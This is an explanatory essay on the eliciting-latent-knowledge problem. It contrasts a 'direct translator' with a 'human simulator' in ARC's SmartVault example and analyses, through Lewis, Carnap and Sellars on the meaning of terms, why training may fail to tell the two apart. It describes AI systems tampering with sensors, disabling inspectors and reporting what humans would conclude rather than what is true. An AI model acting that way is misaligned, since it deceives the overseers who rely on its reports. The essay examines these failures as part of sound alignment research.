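# Descriptions based on appearances and the human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge

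## What are a direct translator and a human simulator?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including things the people asking can't check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two kinds of question-answering system that training might produce. A direct translator answers from the AI system's own representation of what the question is about. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the evidence. Their answers agree when the evidence is good but differ when it is misleading.

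ARC has since dropped most of the solutions its report explored, but researchers still use the distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under imperfect oversight, explains the problem with the same two terms.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues set the problem in an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The building has many sensors and actuators (moving parts that let it act). Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

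The core of that system is a predictor. Given what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, it forecasts the video the camera would record if the vault took them. People watch some of these forecasts and judge whether the outcome looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes one whose forecast the second model rates as good. The design is attractive because people don't need to understand the actions, so the vault can use defences far too complicated for its owner to follow.

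A search that chooses actions by their forecast video can select sensor tampering, which is interference that makes the sensors show something other than what is there. Some action sequences lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is on its pedestal. Others lead to the same video because they replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture. This can happen without any part of the system wanting to deceive anyone.

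Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, perhaps cameras that watch each other, but they do not want to rely on this, since a capable enough planner may find actions that fool every sensor at once. They count a human inspector as one more sensor. In the worst case, the AI system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. They also think it is bad to have to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from its own security system.

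The remedy preferred in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts from the idea that the predictor already "knows" about the tampering. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has interfered with the camera, then the computation behind the forecast must somewhere reflect the interference. The paper doesn't formally define knowledge, but it gives some informal signs of it. One is that a feature of the computation reliably correlates with the fact, and this correlation improves the predictor's forecasts. This is a weak notion of knowledge, but it seems to be enough for the vault. If people could access that feature by asking "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject every plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the tampering works.

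### The reporter and its training

The developers add a component called the reporter to the predictor so that they can ask such questions. The reporter shares the part of the predictor's computation that infers what is happening, but it outputs an answer instead of a video.

The developers have few reliable examples for training the reporter to answer questions. They cannot use cases of clever tampering, because the people supplying the answers would often be wrong. But they can let a weak AI system operate the vault. Its plans are simple enough for people to follow from the video and the list of actions, and everyone notices its clumsy attempts to tamper with a sensor, so people can say with confidence where the diamond is. The developers hope that a reporter that has learned to answer these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues find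 this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already understands the scene and the reporter might only have to put that understanding into words.

### Two models of the same room

To see how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a diagram of a probabilistic model. Each node stands for something that can take different values, such as whether a thief is in the building, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node comes with the probabilities of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means calculating how probable the values of some nodes are given the values of others, as when a doctor reasons from a fever back to an infection.

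The predictor's net has the actions at the top and the two parts of the video, before and after the actions, at the bottom. The nodes in between represent everything else, from general facts such as whether the diamond is in the room to small details such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the nodes for the actions and the first part of the video to their actual values, then infers the rest, including its prediction for the second part of the video.

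The human also has a Bayes net, but with different nodes. To supply answers for training, the human looks at the actions and both parts of the video, infers the values of the other nodes in that net, and answers using the nodes the question is about.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the human are Bayes nets, though nobody believes this of large neural networks or people. The aim is to find a way of training reporters that works however the predictor thinks, so a single coherent case in which a method fails is enough to count against it.

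### How each reporter arrives at an answer

Both reporters need values for the human's nodes because the question is in human terms, but they obtain those values in different ways.

Suppose the human's net has a node for the diamond's location, with the possible values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has one node for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The direct translator goes through the points one by one until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers those coordinates, and sets the human's node to that option. It has a function like this for each human node it needs. After applying these functions, it reads the answer off the human's nodes as the human would.

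The human simulator takes much less from the predictor. It copies the actions, the first part of the video and the forecast of the second part into the human's net. Then it runs the human's own inference to get the beliefs a person would form from that video and those actions, and answers from those beliefs. What the predictor has at the diamond's coordinates affects the answer only if it shows up in the video. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the difference as one between filling in what the human *should* believe, as the direct translator does, and what the human *would* believe, as the human simulator does.

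Christiano and colleagues also work out a version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die from one step to the next by fixed rules. The predictor there keeps track of single cells. The humans of that world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects such as a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally. Let w be a complete history of the grid and p(w) the probability that the predictor gives it. Let G(w) be 1 if the cells in w form a glider at a certain place and time, and 0 if they do not. Finally, let obs(w) be the cell counts that a human would see in w, and h(obs(w)) the probability that a human who saw them would give to a glider's being there. The two reporters then calculate the probability of a glider as follows, with each sum running over all histories:

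- Direct translator: Σ p(w) × G(w)
- Human simulator: Σ p(w) × h(obs(w))

In the second formula, the human's verdict depends on the history only through obs(w), so two histories with the same counts get the same verdict even if their cells behave differently.

The human simulator can report that something may be wrong. In another example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and the vault's actions include repeated access to one location in a computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera. It assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really defending the diamond, so there is a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. A person can notice the memory access but attaches no importance to it, and would have given each of the two events a 1% chance. If the video showed a safe diamond, that person would think tampering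 and a real defence about equally likely. The human simulator therefore splits the 50% evenly, reporting a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, which reflects both the person's doubts and their ignorance of what the memory access does. The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities, 49% and 1%.

### Why they agree in training and part later

The two reporters give the same answers while the weak AI system is in charge. People understand what happened in those cases, so their conclusions are true and both reporters are always right. Both therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the examples provide no basis for selecting one over the other. If anything, the examples favour the human simulator, because people supplied the answers and a reporter that copies people will also copy their occasional mistakes. *The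 Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for an "evaluation simulator", so called because the judge need not be human.

The two differ once a stronger system chooses the actions. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory, and the camera with it, under conditions that look harmless to any human. The predictor's net includes the physics behind this, but the human's does not. The thief leaves with the diamond while the video still shows it on its pedestal. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there, as would any person who had watched the video and read through the actions.

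Tampering is undetectable here if it leaves no sign that a human would notice, and it may never be discovered. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement, includes a case for entrants to consider in which the vault's camera and actuators are connected to a convincing simulation instead of the real room. Nothing the owner did later would then reveal the tampering. A human simulator would not protect against this. The search would again reward plans that fool people, and the reporter's answers would make those plans look sound.

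### Ontology mismatch and plain questions

Direct translation was easy in the diamond example because a list of what is at each point in space is close to how people think about where things are. The predictor's variables may be much stranger. When they do not match human concepts, there is an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world.

A predictor might describe everything as physical fields in constant change. It would have no variable for a chair, and nothing in its description would stay the same for a minute. A person might still ask it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Christiano and colleagues hold that the answer should be yes if the chair has simply stood there, because the person explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 by assuming it is the same chair. If somebody replaced it with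 a carefully chosen double in between, it would be plainly wrong to answer that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it.

A direct translator for this predictor needs a function from fields to chairs. Christiano and colleagues concede that they can't specify precisely what such functions should do, and that they don't even have a reason to expect them to exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each somehow corresponds to reality, so one could translate from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net. This is more a hope about how translation might work than an account of it. Friedl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the AI system's model has the same variables as the world it describes. The human simulator largely avoids the problem because it needs only the actions and the video from the predictor. Much of the 2021 report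 therefore discusses penalties that might push training towards the direct translator.

To limit such puzzles, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers only plain questions about concrete things, where the right answer is unambiguous to anyone who understands what happened. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but someone replacing its atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years is not, and a reporter isn't required to get such unclear cases right. The paper suggests that plain questions may be enough for safety, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

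The restriction assumes that "the diamond is in the room" has a definite meaning, and that the human simulator's answer about the stolen diamond is false under that meaning. ARC's later post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to pick out the cases in which the diamond will "actually" remain in the vault (the quotation marks are ARC's). The predictor may contain one quantity that tracks the stone and another that tracks what people would conclude about it, and the two agree in every case that people can check. Something has to make the word "diamond" refer to the stone. A description of what people mean by the word is a natural candidate, and the question is whether any such description can determine which reporter is right.

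## How does a description fix what "diamond" means, and why does it lean on appearances?

Philosophers of science have faced a similar question about words such as "electron". Nobody can point to an electron, so physicists introduce the word through a theory of what electrons do, and the theory has to give the word its meaning. Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed a method that shows how a theory can do this. The method also works for everyday words such as "diamond" if we replace the theory with the things everyone believes about diamonds.

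### How a theory defines its own words

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the method with a detective who gathers a household in the drawing room and reconstructs a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names used this way, but they understand them because each name stands for whoever did what the detective says its bearer did. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they can conclude that X is Plum. This identity follows from the way the detective introduced the name, so nobody has to make a separate decision to identify the two.

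In general, let T[t; o] be the whole theory, written as one long sentence. Here t stands for the new terms and o for the terms the audience understood beforehand. Replacing the new terms with variables gives T[x; o], which is true of some things and false of others. The things of which it is true *realise* the theory. Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis each built something different from this formula:

- Ramsey sentence: ∃x T[x; o], or "something realises the theory"
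- Carnap sentence: ∃x T[x; o] → T[t; o], or "if anything realises the theory, the things that t names do"
- Lewis's definition: t = the one and only x such that T[x; o]

The Ramsey sentence contains none of the new terms, yet it implies exactly the same old-term sentences as the theory. Carnap took it to be the theory's factual content, and took the conditional to be the part that gives the new terms their meaning. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis objects that when several things realise the theory, the conditional doesn't settle which of them the terms name. He therefore requires exactly one realisation. If nothing realises the theory, its terms name nothing, as happened with "phlogiston", a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. The terms also name nothing if two things realise the theory, because each term is meant to name the only occupant of its role.

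Suppose two quantities inside the predictor satisfy the description of "diamond" equally well, one tracking the stone and the other tracking what people would conclude about it. Under Lewis's rule, the word then refers to neither, so neither reporter's answer would count as true. Under Carnap's rule, it could refer to either. Lewis thinks the choice between the rules is partly a question about usage. His account is right if people who discovered a second realisation would call the theory false, and Carnap's is right if they would still call it true.

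Lewis allows for mistakes, since everyday descriptions are seldom perfectly true. If the detective gets the time of Y's trip to the attic wrong by twenty minutes, his story is true of nobody, but "Y" still names Peacock, because a slightly corrected story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard. For everyday beliefs, Lewis requires only that most be true. A word then names whatever comes closest to satisfying the description, provided it comes close enough and nothing else comes equally close. He admits that this kind of closeness is hard to analyse.

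A description requires a word's referent to stand in certain relations to evidence, other concepts, and causes and effects. Together, these relations are the word's *concept role*. Under the *descriptive standard*, a word refers to whatever best satisfies its concept role. A longer description isn't always better because, as Lewis points out, a stronger theory is less likely to be true of several things but more likely to be true of none.

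Nobody introduced the word "diamond" by stating a theory. Lewis had the same difficulty with "pain". His answer was to collect the platitudes that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, and to treat them as if some ancient genius had proposed them as a theory. He calls this story a myth, and a good one if our words mean what they would have meant had it been true. Lewis's *Naming the Colours* (1997) treats colour words in the same way. Lewis says he has not tested whether the myth is a good one. It is only a working hypothesis, and anyone who extends the method to "diamond" relies on the same hypothesis.

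### Meaning as a set of moves

Wilfrid Sellars, from whom Lewis took the myth, holds in *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974) that to state what an utterance means is to classify it by its function, or role, in a language, much as calling a piece a pawn classifies it by its function in chess. He distinguishes three types of linguistic behaviour. In a language entry transition, a speaker responds to something perceived, as when someone looks at a red object and says "This is red". An intra-linguistic move leads from one sentence to another, for example from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". In a language departure transition, a speaker does what they say they will do, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it. Theories that explain meaning by such patterns are called conceptual role semantics, or inferential role semantics when they emphasise inference.

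For "diamond", the entry move goes from a picture of a diamond on its pedestal to the thought that the diamond is there. A move between concepts goes from "nobody has removed it" to "it is still there". Sellars's departures end in action. For example, the vault's owner might call the police after concluding that the diamond is gone. A move from a thought about the diamond to an expectation about what the camera will show is more useful for comparison with a predictor.

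Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars does not clearly explain what these moves and transitions are. A list of moves is also not enough to choose between reporters, because it describes how people use a word, and the dispute is about what the word refers to. The descriptive standard can close this gap by turning each move into a condition on the referent. People move from "the camera shows a diamond" to "the diamond is there", so the referent should be something that is usually present when the camera shows a diamond. More generally, the referent should be whatever makes the moves reliable.

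### The role of "diamond"

Six clauses give a workable concept role for "diamond" in the vault:

1. **Entry clause:** If the camera shows a diamond and nothing looks wrong, conclude that the diamond is there.
2. **Expectation clause:** If the diamond is there, expect the camera to show it.
3. **Report clause:** Attentive observers say "the diamond is there" when and only when it is.
4. **Linking clause:** If nobody removes the diamond, it stays.
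5. **Causal clause:** The diamond's being there is what makes the camera show it.
6. **Independence clause:** The diamond can be gone although every observer concludes that it is there.

The term to define is "the diamond's being there". Lewis's method allows this, since his terms can name states and properties as well as objects. The variable x then ranges over quantities that are computable from the predictor's internal state and have the value yes or no in each case, including each reporter's answer.

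The linking clause stands for many others, such as that a diamond in a thief's pack is no longer on the pedestal, or that a diamond doesn't melt in a warm room. These clauses use other words, such as "thief" and "removes", which also need referents. Lewis would define all the words together, so a candidate referent for "diamond" has to fit with the candidates for the others.

The entry, expectation and report clauses mention the diamond's being there, but otherwise only what the camera shows, how things look and what observers say. "Shows a diamond" describes a picture here, so it does not presuppose the word it is supposed to help define. It is true of footage of a glass copy, or of a good animation, and a person can apply it without knowing anything about the room. The report clause mentions a sentence in quotation marks, which someone could recognise by its sound alone. Lewis considers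 a pair of definitions that really are circular, in which "red" means the property that tends to cause sensations of red, and "sensation of red" means the state that red things tend to cause. He thinks both definitions could be correct, but that nobody could discover both meanings from the definitions alone.

The other clauses are not only about appearances. Removal is an event in the room, whether or not a camera records it. The causal clause describes how the room and the video are connected, and under the independence clause, what observers conclude doesn't settle whether the diamond is there. Still, five of the six clauses mention the camera or the observers. This makes the concept role *observation-laden*, which means that most of its clauses mention appearances or observers' reports.

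Different clauses might make the description rely somewhat less on appearances. A gemmologist would add that a diamond is a crystal of carbon, and perhaps people were referring to this all along, even while they picked diamonds out by their looks. But the gemmologist's instruments produce readings, which someone also has to look at.

### Learning and testing words by looking

Descriptions begin to lean on appearances when people learn words. Sellars imagines a child who at first makes noises that merely sound like words. The child's trainers encourage "This is red" in front of red things and discourage it elsewhere, until the response becomes reliable. The child conforms to the rule before understanding it. Trainers can correct only the mistakes they notice, so people most often rehearse the parts of a concept role that connect the word with what everyone present can see.

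This explains why appearances are prominent in the role, but they are only part of it. Sellars holds that a child's noises become words only when they function properly in the language, both in inference and in response to things. He also holds that a child learns descriptive and logical words together, rather than descriptive words first and logical ones later.

Carnap (1936), in the first part of "Testability and Meaning", made the classic attempt to tie the meaning of words to tests. He first shows why "x is soluble in water" can't be defined as "whenever x is put into water, x dissolves". Consider a wooden match that burnt completely yesterday and was never in water. It never failed to dissolve in water, so the definition makes it soluble. Defining "this vault contains a diamond" as "whenever anyone looks into this vault, they see a diamond" would fail in the same way, because every vault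 that nobody ever looks into would count as containing a diamond.

Carnap's remedy is to introduce such words by *reduction sentences* instead of defining them. Let Q₁ be a test condition, Q₂ the result of the test and Q₃ the new term. A reduction sentence has the form Q₁ → (Q₂ → Q₃), which means that if the test takes place, a positive result shows that the term applies. In the bilateral form, Q₁ → (Q₃ ↔ Q₂), a negative result also shows that the term doesn't apply. For example, if a thing is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This sentence doesn't settle whether a thing that is never put into water is soluble.

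The entry clause has the first form, where Q₁ is the condition "nothing looks wrong", Q₂ is the result "the camera shows a diamond" and Q₃ is the new term "the diamond is there". The expectation clause adds the converse, Q₁ → (Q₃ → Q₂), so if nothing looks wrong and the diamond is there, the camera shows a diamond. Together, the two clauses form a bilateral reduction sentence for "the diamond is there".

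A reduction sentence gives a term meaning only where the test condition holds. Carnap calls the remaining cases a region of indeterminateness, where neither the term nor its negation applies. Further laws can shrink this region. If two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble, then the burnt match was insoluble, because other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve. Some indeterminateness remains, since some substances may never come into contact with water. Linking clauses similarly reduce indeterminateness for the diamond. If it was on the pedestal at noon and nobody has removed it since, it is there at one o'clock, even if the camera was off.

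A word can also have several tests. In Carnap's example, physicists can measure the strength of an electric current by the heat in the wire, the movement of a magnetic needle or the silver that the current separates from a solution. A single bilateral reduction sentence is only a convention about how to use a word, but several for the same word make a factual claim, because they imply that the tests agree. If the owner puts a scale under the pedestal and adopts a second reduction sentence based on its reading, the two sentences imply that the camera and the scale will agree whenever both test conditions hold. If they ever disagree, no quantity satisfies both sentences, and the best candidate is at most a near-realisation.

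What the reduction sentence implies about the vault depends on how one states its test condition. If the condition is that nothing *looks* wrong, people can check it, but undetectable tampering also meets it, so the sentence wrongly implies that a stolen diamond is still there. Tampering would violate the condition that nothing *is* wrong with the camera, so with that condition the sentence implies nothing about whether the stolen diamond is there. This avoids the mistake, but people can't tell by looking whether the condition holds, so tying the word "diamond" to tests then relies on a fact that the tests may not reveal.

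### The terms that human and predictor share

Descriptions lean on appearances partly because of human habits, which a careful author might try to correct by writing more clauses about the room and fewer about the camera. In the vault, there is a second reason that is harder to remove.

When two people talk, the old terms in a definition can be of any kind. Lewis says that the "O" in his "O-terms" does not stand for "observational". The detective may use "attic", "because" or a calculation of a bullet's path, as long as his listeners understand them. Carnap wanted the old terms to belong to a language of observation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) reviews philosophers' trouble defining such a language. Critics asked whether a person wearing glasses observes anything, and how to classify colour words, which Newton applied to particles too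 small to see. Carnap accepted that observability is a matter of degree. Lewis doesn't need this boundary, because he only separates terms the audience already understood from terms it didn't.

A jeweller can explain "diamond" to a customer with words like "stone", "hard" and "steal" because the customer already understands them. The developers of a reporter don't have this advantage when they look for the diamond in the predictor. If their description contains "removes", they first have to find whatever in the predictor corresponds to removal, which is the same sort of problem as finding the diamond. If there is an ontology mismatch, there may be nothing in the predictor that corresponds to removal in any simple way.

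At the start, the only o-terms the developers can be sure of are the actions, the video and the human answers. In the setting of Christiano and colleagues, people and the predictor work with the same sequence of actions and the same footage, so nobody has to work out which part of the predictor's data is the video. The human answers are also shared, because the training process compares the reporter's answers with them.

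Even this common ground is limited. In the earlier example of repeated access to one memory location, the person and the predictor have the same record of the action, but only the predictor has learned what such an action can do to the camera. Both identify the same item, which is all that is needed to hold a term fixed in T[x; o].

*ELK Thought Dump*, an essay that relates the problem to theories of meaning, attributes the difficulty to the difference between the agents' sensors. An agent that learns only to predict its own observations develops a private language for them, and it isn't clear what it would mean to translate its beliefs into another agent's language. People avoid this problem among themselves by using shared frameworks. For example, "west" is easier to share than "left" because it doesn't depend on which way the speaker is facing. Such a framework for the predictor and its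 users would supply the missing o-terms. The essay proposes a probability model that covers both the predictor's computation and the events people ask about, but acknowledges that building it would already require solving a problem of translation between ontologies.

Some additions, such as the numbering of the video's frames, look fairly safe. "Because" looks less safe. It is an o-term for the detective's listeners, but developers would have to establish which relations among the predictor's variables count as causal before they could use it for the predictor.

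Lewis discussed what happens when the old terms are this limited. John Winnie had offered a proof that scientific theories can never have a unique realisation. Lewis replied that the proof lets words such as "bigger than" change their meaning when they apply to theoretical entities, whereas he holds their meaning fixed for everything. He added that anyone who tried to interpret theoretical terms using only an observation language might well run into "trouble with multiple realizations", but that this was not his project. The developers do face this trouble, because they cannot hold "inside" or "removes" fixed for the predictor until they know what those words refer to in it. If no terms are fixed, almost anything would satisfy the description.

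Lewis also had a second account of meaning, but it avoids the problem only for someone who already knows what it is for the diamond to be there. As *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* explains, words in this account get their meaning from conventions about when to utter sentences, such as a convention to say "it's raining" only when it is raining. The corresponding convention for the diamond is very close to the report clause. Someone who has only the record of what people said, and of what was on the screen when they said it, can't apply that convention directly and has only the o-terms that were available before.

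### Concepts that observers' verdicts settle

For some concepts, a description can rely heavily on observers without being faulty. If every suitable audience finds a joke funny, and still does on reflection, it is hard to see what could make the joke unfunny. Philosophers call such concepts *response-dependent*, a term Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. A principle of the following form is true simply because of what the concept is: x is funny if and only if suitable observers, in suitable conditions, would find x funny.

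A similar sentence about the diamond could also be true. Observers with good eyesight and an honest view of the pedestal will judge that the diamond is there if and only if it is. Crispin Wright therefore concentrates on which side of such a sentence explains the other. His model is the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them. The verdict of a suitable audience plausibly helps to make a joke funny. But observers judge that the diamond is there because it is there, and their verdict is only evidence. Wright also requires a specification of the suitable conditions that doesn't presuppose the facts the verdicts are meant to settle. "An honest view of the pedestal" fails this requirement, since a view is honest only if it shows what is there.

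Philip Pettit distinguishes how people acquire a concept from what the concept is about. He argues that human responses help determine what all our basic terms refer to, including terms for things that would be the same if nobody responded to them. If he is right, the child who learned "diamond" by looking may still have learned a word for something that doesn't depend on anyone looking.

The meaning of "red" is disputed. Suppose a drug permanently altered everyone's eyes so that grass looked the way tomatoes look now. Grass would have become red if being red means looking red to normal observers, whoever they may be, but it would still be green, and everyone would be wrong about it, if "red" names the surface property that in fact makes tomatoes look as they do. The definition of "red" as the property that tends to cause sensations of red, which Lewis mentions in his discussion of circles,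 allows both readings.

Under the descriptive standard, "funny" and "diamond" differ in how much weight the report clause has. Lewis describes a parallel case for pain, where one platitude might be that nobody believes they are in pain unless they are. If this is merely one of many platitudes, most of which have to be true, people can sometimes be mistaken about their own pain. But if nothing counts even as a near-realisation without satisfying it perfectly, such a mistake is impossible. If the second of two states ever occurred without the first, the two would not be pain and the belief that one is in pain. Lewis neither accepts nor rejects this view of pain. If the report clause were equally indispensable to the role of "diamond", no state that attentive observers were ever wrong about could be the diamond's being there. "Funny" may work that way, but people who talk about stolen diamonds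 and clever fakes plainly don't use "diamond" that way.

When a concept is response-dependent, the direct translator itself has to simulate observers. It matters, though, which observers it simulates and what they have in front of them. Suppose a comedian performs in the vault, and the question is whether the performance was funny. With histories w and their probabilities p(w) as in the Game of Life example, let R(w) be 1 if a suitable audience in the room would have found the performance funny, and 0 if not. Let h(obs(w)) now be the probability that a person who had only the recording would give to its being funny. Then:

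- Direct translator: Σ p(w) × R(w)
- Human simulator: Σ p(w) × h(obs(w))

If someone tampers with the microphone so that the recording contains better jokes, the second formula gives the wrong answer, even though "funny" depends on responses. The two formulas agree when the recording gives its audience everything a suitable audience would need.

The human simulator is guaranteed to translate correctly only when the question is about how the person at the screen would respond. For example, it correctly answers "Would someone who watched this video conclude that the diamond is there?" even when the camera is showing a fake. But an owner who asks whether the diamond is there is asking about the diamond itself.

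## Why does "what a human would conclude" fit the description on every training case?

Two different arguments lead to the conclusion that the human simulator's answers may satisfy the description of "diamond" just as well as the direct translator's. The *argument from coincidence* starts from the two reporters' agreement in every training case, while the *argument from construction* starts from how the human simulator arrives at its answers. People easily confuse the two, but they rest on different assumptions, and a remedy for one can fail to address the other.

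### The argument from coincidence

On training cases 1 to n, each candidate referent x for "the diamond's being there" amounts to a list of yes-or-no values, x(1), …, x(n). Let d be the quantity in the predictor that tracks the diamond, and h the quantity that tracks what a human would conclude. People understood every training case correctly, so d(i) = h(i) for every i.

Suppose the developers check a clause by a procedure that uses only a candidate's list of values and facts about the cases that don't depend on the candidate. The lists for d and h are identical, so the procedure must give the same result for both. To check the entry clause, for example, the developers could count the cases in which the camera shows a diamond and nothing looks wrong, but x is "no". To check the linking clause, they could count the cases in which nobody removed the diamond but x changed from "yes" to "no".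 Each count is the same for d and h, and adding more clauses checked this way would not distinguish them.

h also fits the causal and independence clauses if the developers check them in this way. If they test the causal clause only by looking at whether the video shows a diamond when x is yes, h passes whenever d does. The independence clause describes a situation that never occurs in training, where the diamond is gone but every observer concludes that it is there.

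This argument applies to any two quantities that agree on the training cases. "The diamond is there, or training is over" also agrees with d on all of them. Nobody would think "diamond" means that, so people must be relying on something besides agreement with the cases. The argument also gives no reason to expect h rather than d, since it applies equally to both. A single case where h and d differ would separate them, provided somebody could supply the correct answer.

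### Better answers and better simulators

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to get such cases. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person watching. The operator, who knows what really happened, then supplies the training answers.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer checks weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies this observer now gives a wrong answer that training can penalise.

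Christiano and colleagues point out that this rules out one human simulator but leaves a better one. The operator's trick uses only ideas the observer could follow if they were explained. A reporter could therefore simulate a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses or, more generally, makes the best inferences possible within the human Bayes net. It would miss a trick only when the predictor did too, and then the direct translator would also be wrong. The two candidates again agree on every training case, but h now stands for what a very thorough human would conclude.

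The next proposal uses AI assistants to extend human knowledge, so that the operator can invent tricks that go beyond present science. Even if the assistants are honest and competent, h can improve along with the people it simulates. It becomes what humans would conclude with the best understanding they could reach within the computing budget. The predictor may still have learned more, because gradient descent adjusts its parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, without anyone having to understand the result. People and their assistants might need far more computation to reach the same knowledge in a form humans can follow.

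Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt whichever Bayes net best predicts the videos. That would close the gap in knowledge, but the best net might have no node for diamonds, and then it is unclear how people could use it to answer questions about anything except the observations.

These improvements are useful, and an owner who fears only ordinary burglars might be quite satisfied with a reporter that simulates a thorough human expert. But they change which human h simulates, and h can still differ from d wherever the predictor has information that this human lacks.

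### The argument from construction

We might expect the clauses that link concepts to expose h, because a quantity that merely resembled the diamond's presence could fit the video and still contradict the reporter's other answers. For example, the reporter might say that the diamond is on its pedestal and also in the thief's pack. Developers could check for such contradictions by asking many questions about the same case.

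The human simulator is well suited to this test because it fills in all the human's concepts at once. The human inference it runs yields a joint probability distribution over every node in the human net, which gives a probability to each combination of values, such as "the diamond is on its pedestal, nobody came in and the camera works". These probabilities reflect the human's beliefs about how thieves, doors, cameras and diamonds affect one another, because those beliefs are part of the net.

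We can state the point exactly. Let o be the observations, meaning the actions and both parts of the video, including the part that the predictor forecasts. Let a = (a₁, …, aₖ) be a joint answer to k questions about the human's concepts, and let P(a | o) be the probability that the human's model gives to that joint answer in view of the observations. Suppose the developers use this probability as a reporter's score. It measures how believable the whole set of answers is to someone who has only the human's model and the observations. Define the human simulator's answer as the most probable one:

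- s(o) = the joint answer a that makes P(a | o) largest

Then, for any joint answer r that any reporter might give:

- P(r | o) ≤ P(s(o) | o)

This is true by definition, since s(o) is the answer with the highest score. The simulator does at least as well as every other reporter in each case, so its total over many cases is also at least as high, whether we add the scores or their logarithms.

If the predictor is right about what happened, the direct translator gives the true joint answer. It scores as well as the human simulator only when that answer is also a best guess of the human's model. Suppose a thief has stolen the diamond and corrupted the camera in a way no human would notice. The human's model might assign a probability of 0.97 to "the diamond is there, nobody came in and the camera works", and 0.001 to "the diamond is gone, a thief came in and the camera is corrupted". The human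 simulator gives the first answer and scores 0.97, while the direct translator gives the second and scores 0.001.

The links between concepts hold for a similar reason. If the human's model treats a link as certain, every joint answer that violates it has probability zero. Some joint answer has a probability above zero, so the most probable one can't violate the link. Other links are only likely, such as the rule that a diamond stays where it is if nobody removes it. The most probable answer violates such a rule only when the rest of the evidence makes a violation more believable.

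The argument from coincidence implies that the human simulator and the direct translator tie on the training cases. The argument from construction shows that no reporter can score higher than the simulator in any case, whether or not people understood it, and that the direct translator scores lower whenever the human's best guess is wrong. If "best satisfies the concept role" meant "gets the highest score of this kind", the descriptive standard would favour the human simulator in exactly the cases where the difference matters.

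But this argument depends on the choice of score. If the training answers come from an operator who knows more than the observations reveal, the score measures agreement with the operator, and the inequality doesn't apply. A simulator of a thorough observer may still do as well as the direct translator on those cases, but only because their answers happen to match. The developers could also test what a candidate does inside the predictor, which P(a | o) doesn't measure.

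### Three hiding places

The argument from construction has a complication if the reporter answers each question separately. Suppose the owner knows the diamond is in exactly one of three boxes, A, B or C, but has no idea which. For each box, the reporter must say whether the diamond is in it. The probability that box A is empty is 2/3, so the best guess about A is "not here". The same is true of B and C. Each answer is reasonable, but together they imply that the diamond is in none of the boxes, which the owner knows to be false.

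This isn't a slip in the reasoning, because a reporter that earns a point for each correct answer does best by making this impossible claim:

| Answers for A, B and C | Probability that all three are right | Expected number of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 0 | 2 |
| yes, no, no | 1/3 | 5/3 |

If the reporter answers no for all three boxes, it is always right about two of them. If it names box A, it is right about all three a third of the time and about only one otherwise.

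Developers can't rely on contradictions like this one to catch human simulators, because joint inference removes them. When the score is the probability of the whole set of answers, answering no for all three boxes scores zero, and the highest-scoring set places the diamond in exactly one box. Here the three boxes tie, so the simulator needs a tie-breaking rule, such as picking the first box alphabetically or drawing one at random. Its answers are then consistent, but they contain no more information about where the diamond is than the owner already has.

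Suppose instead that the owner gives box A a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, and that the predictor has correctly inferred that the diamond is in B. If the owner judges each box separately, the best guess is still "no" for all three. Joint inference makes the simulator's answers consistent, but it wrongly names A, which gets a joint score of 0.4. The direct translator correctly names B and scores only 0.3.

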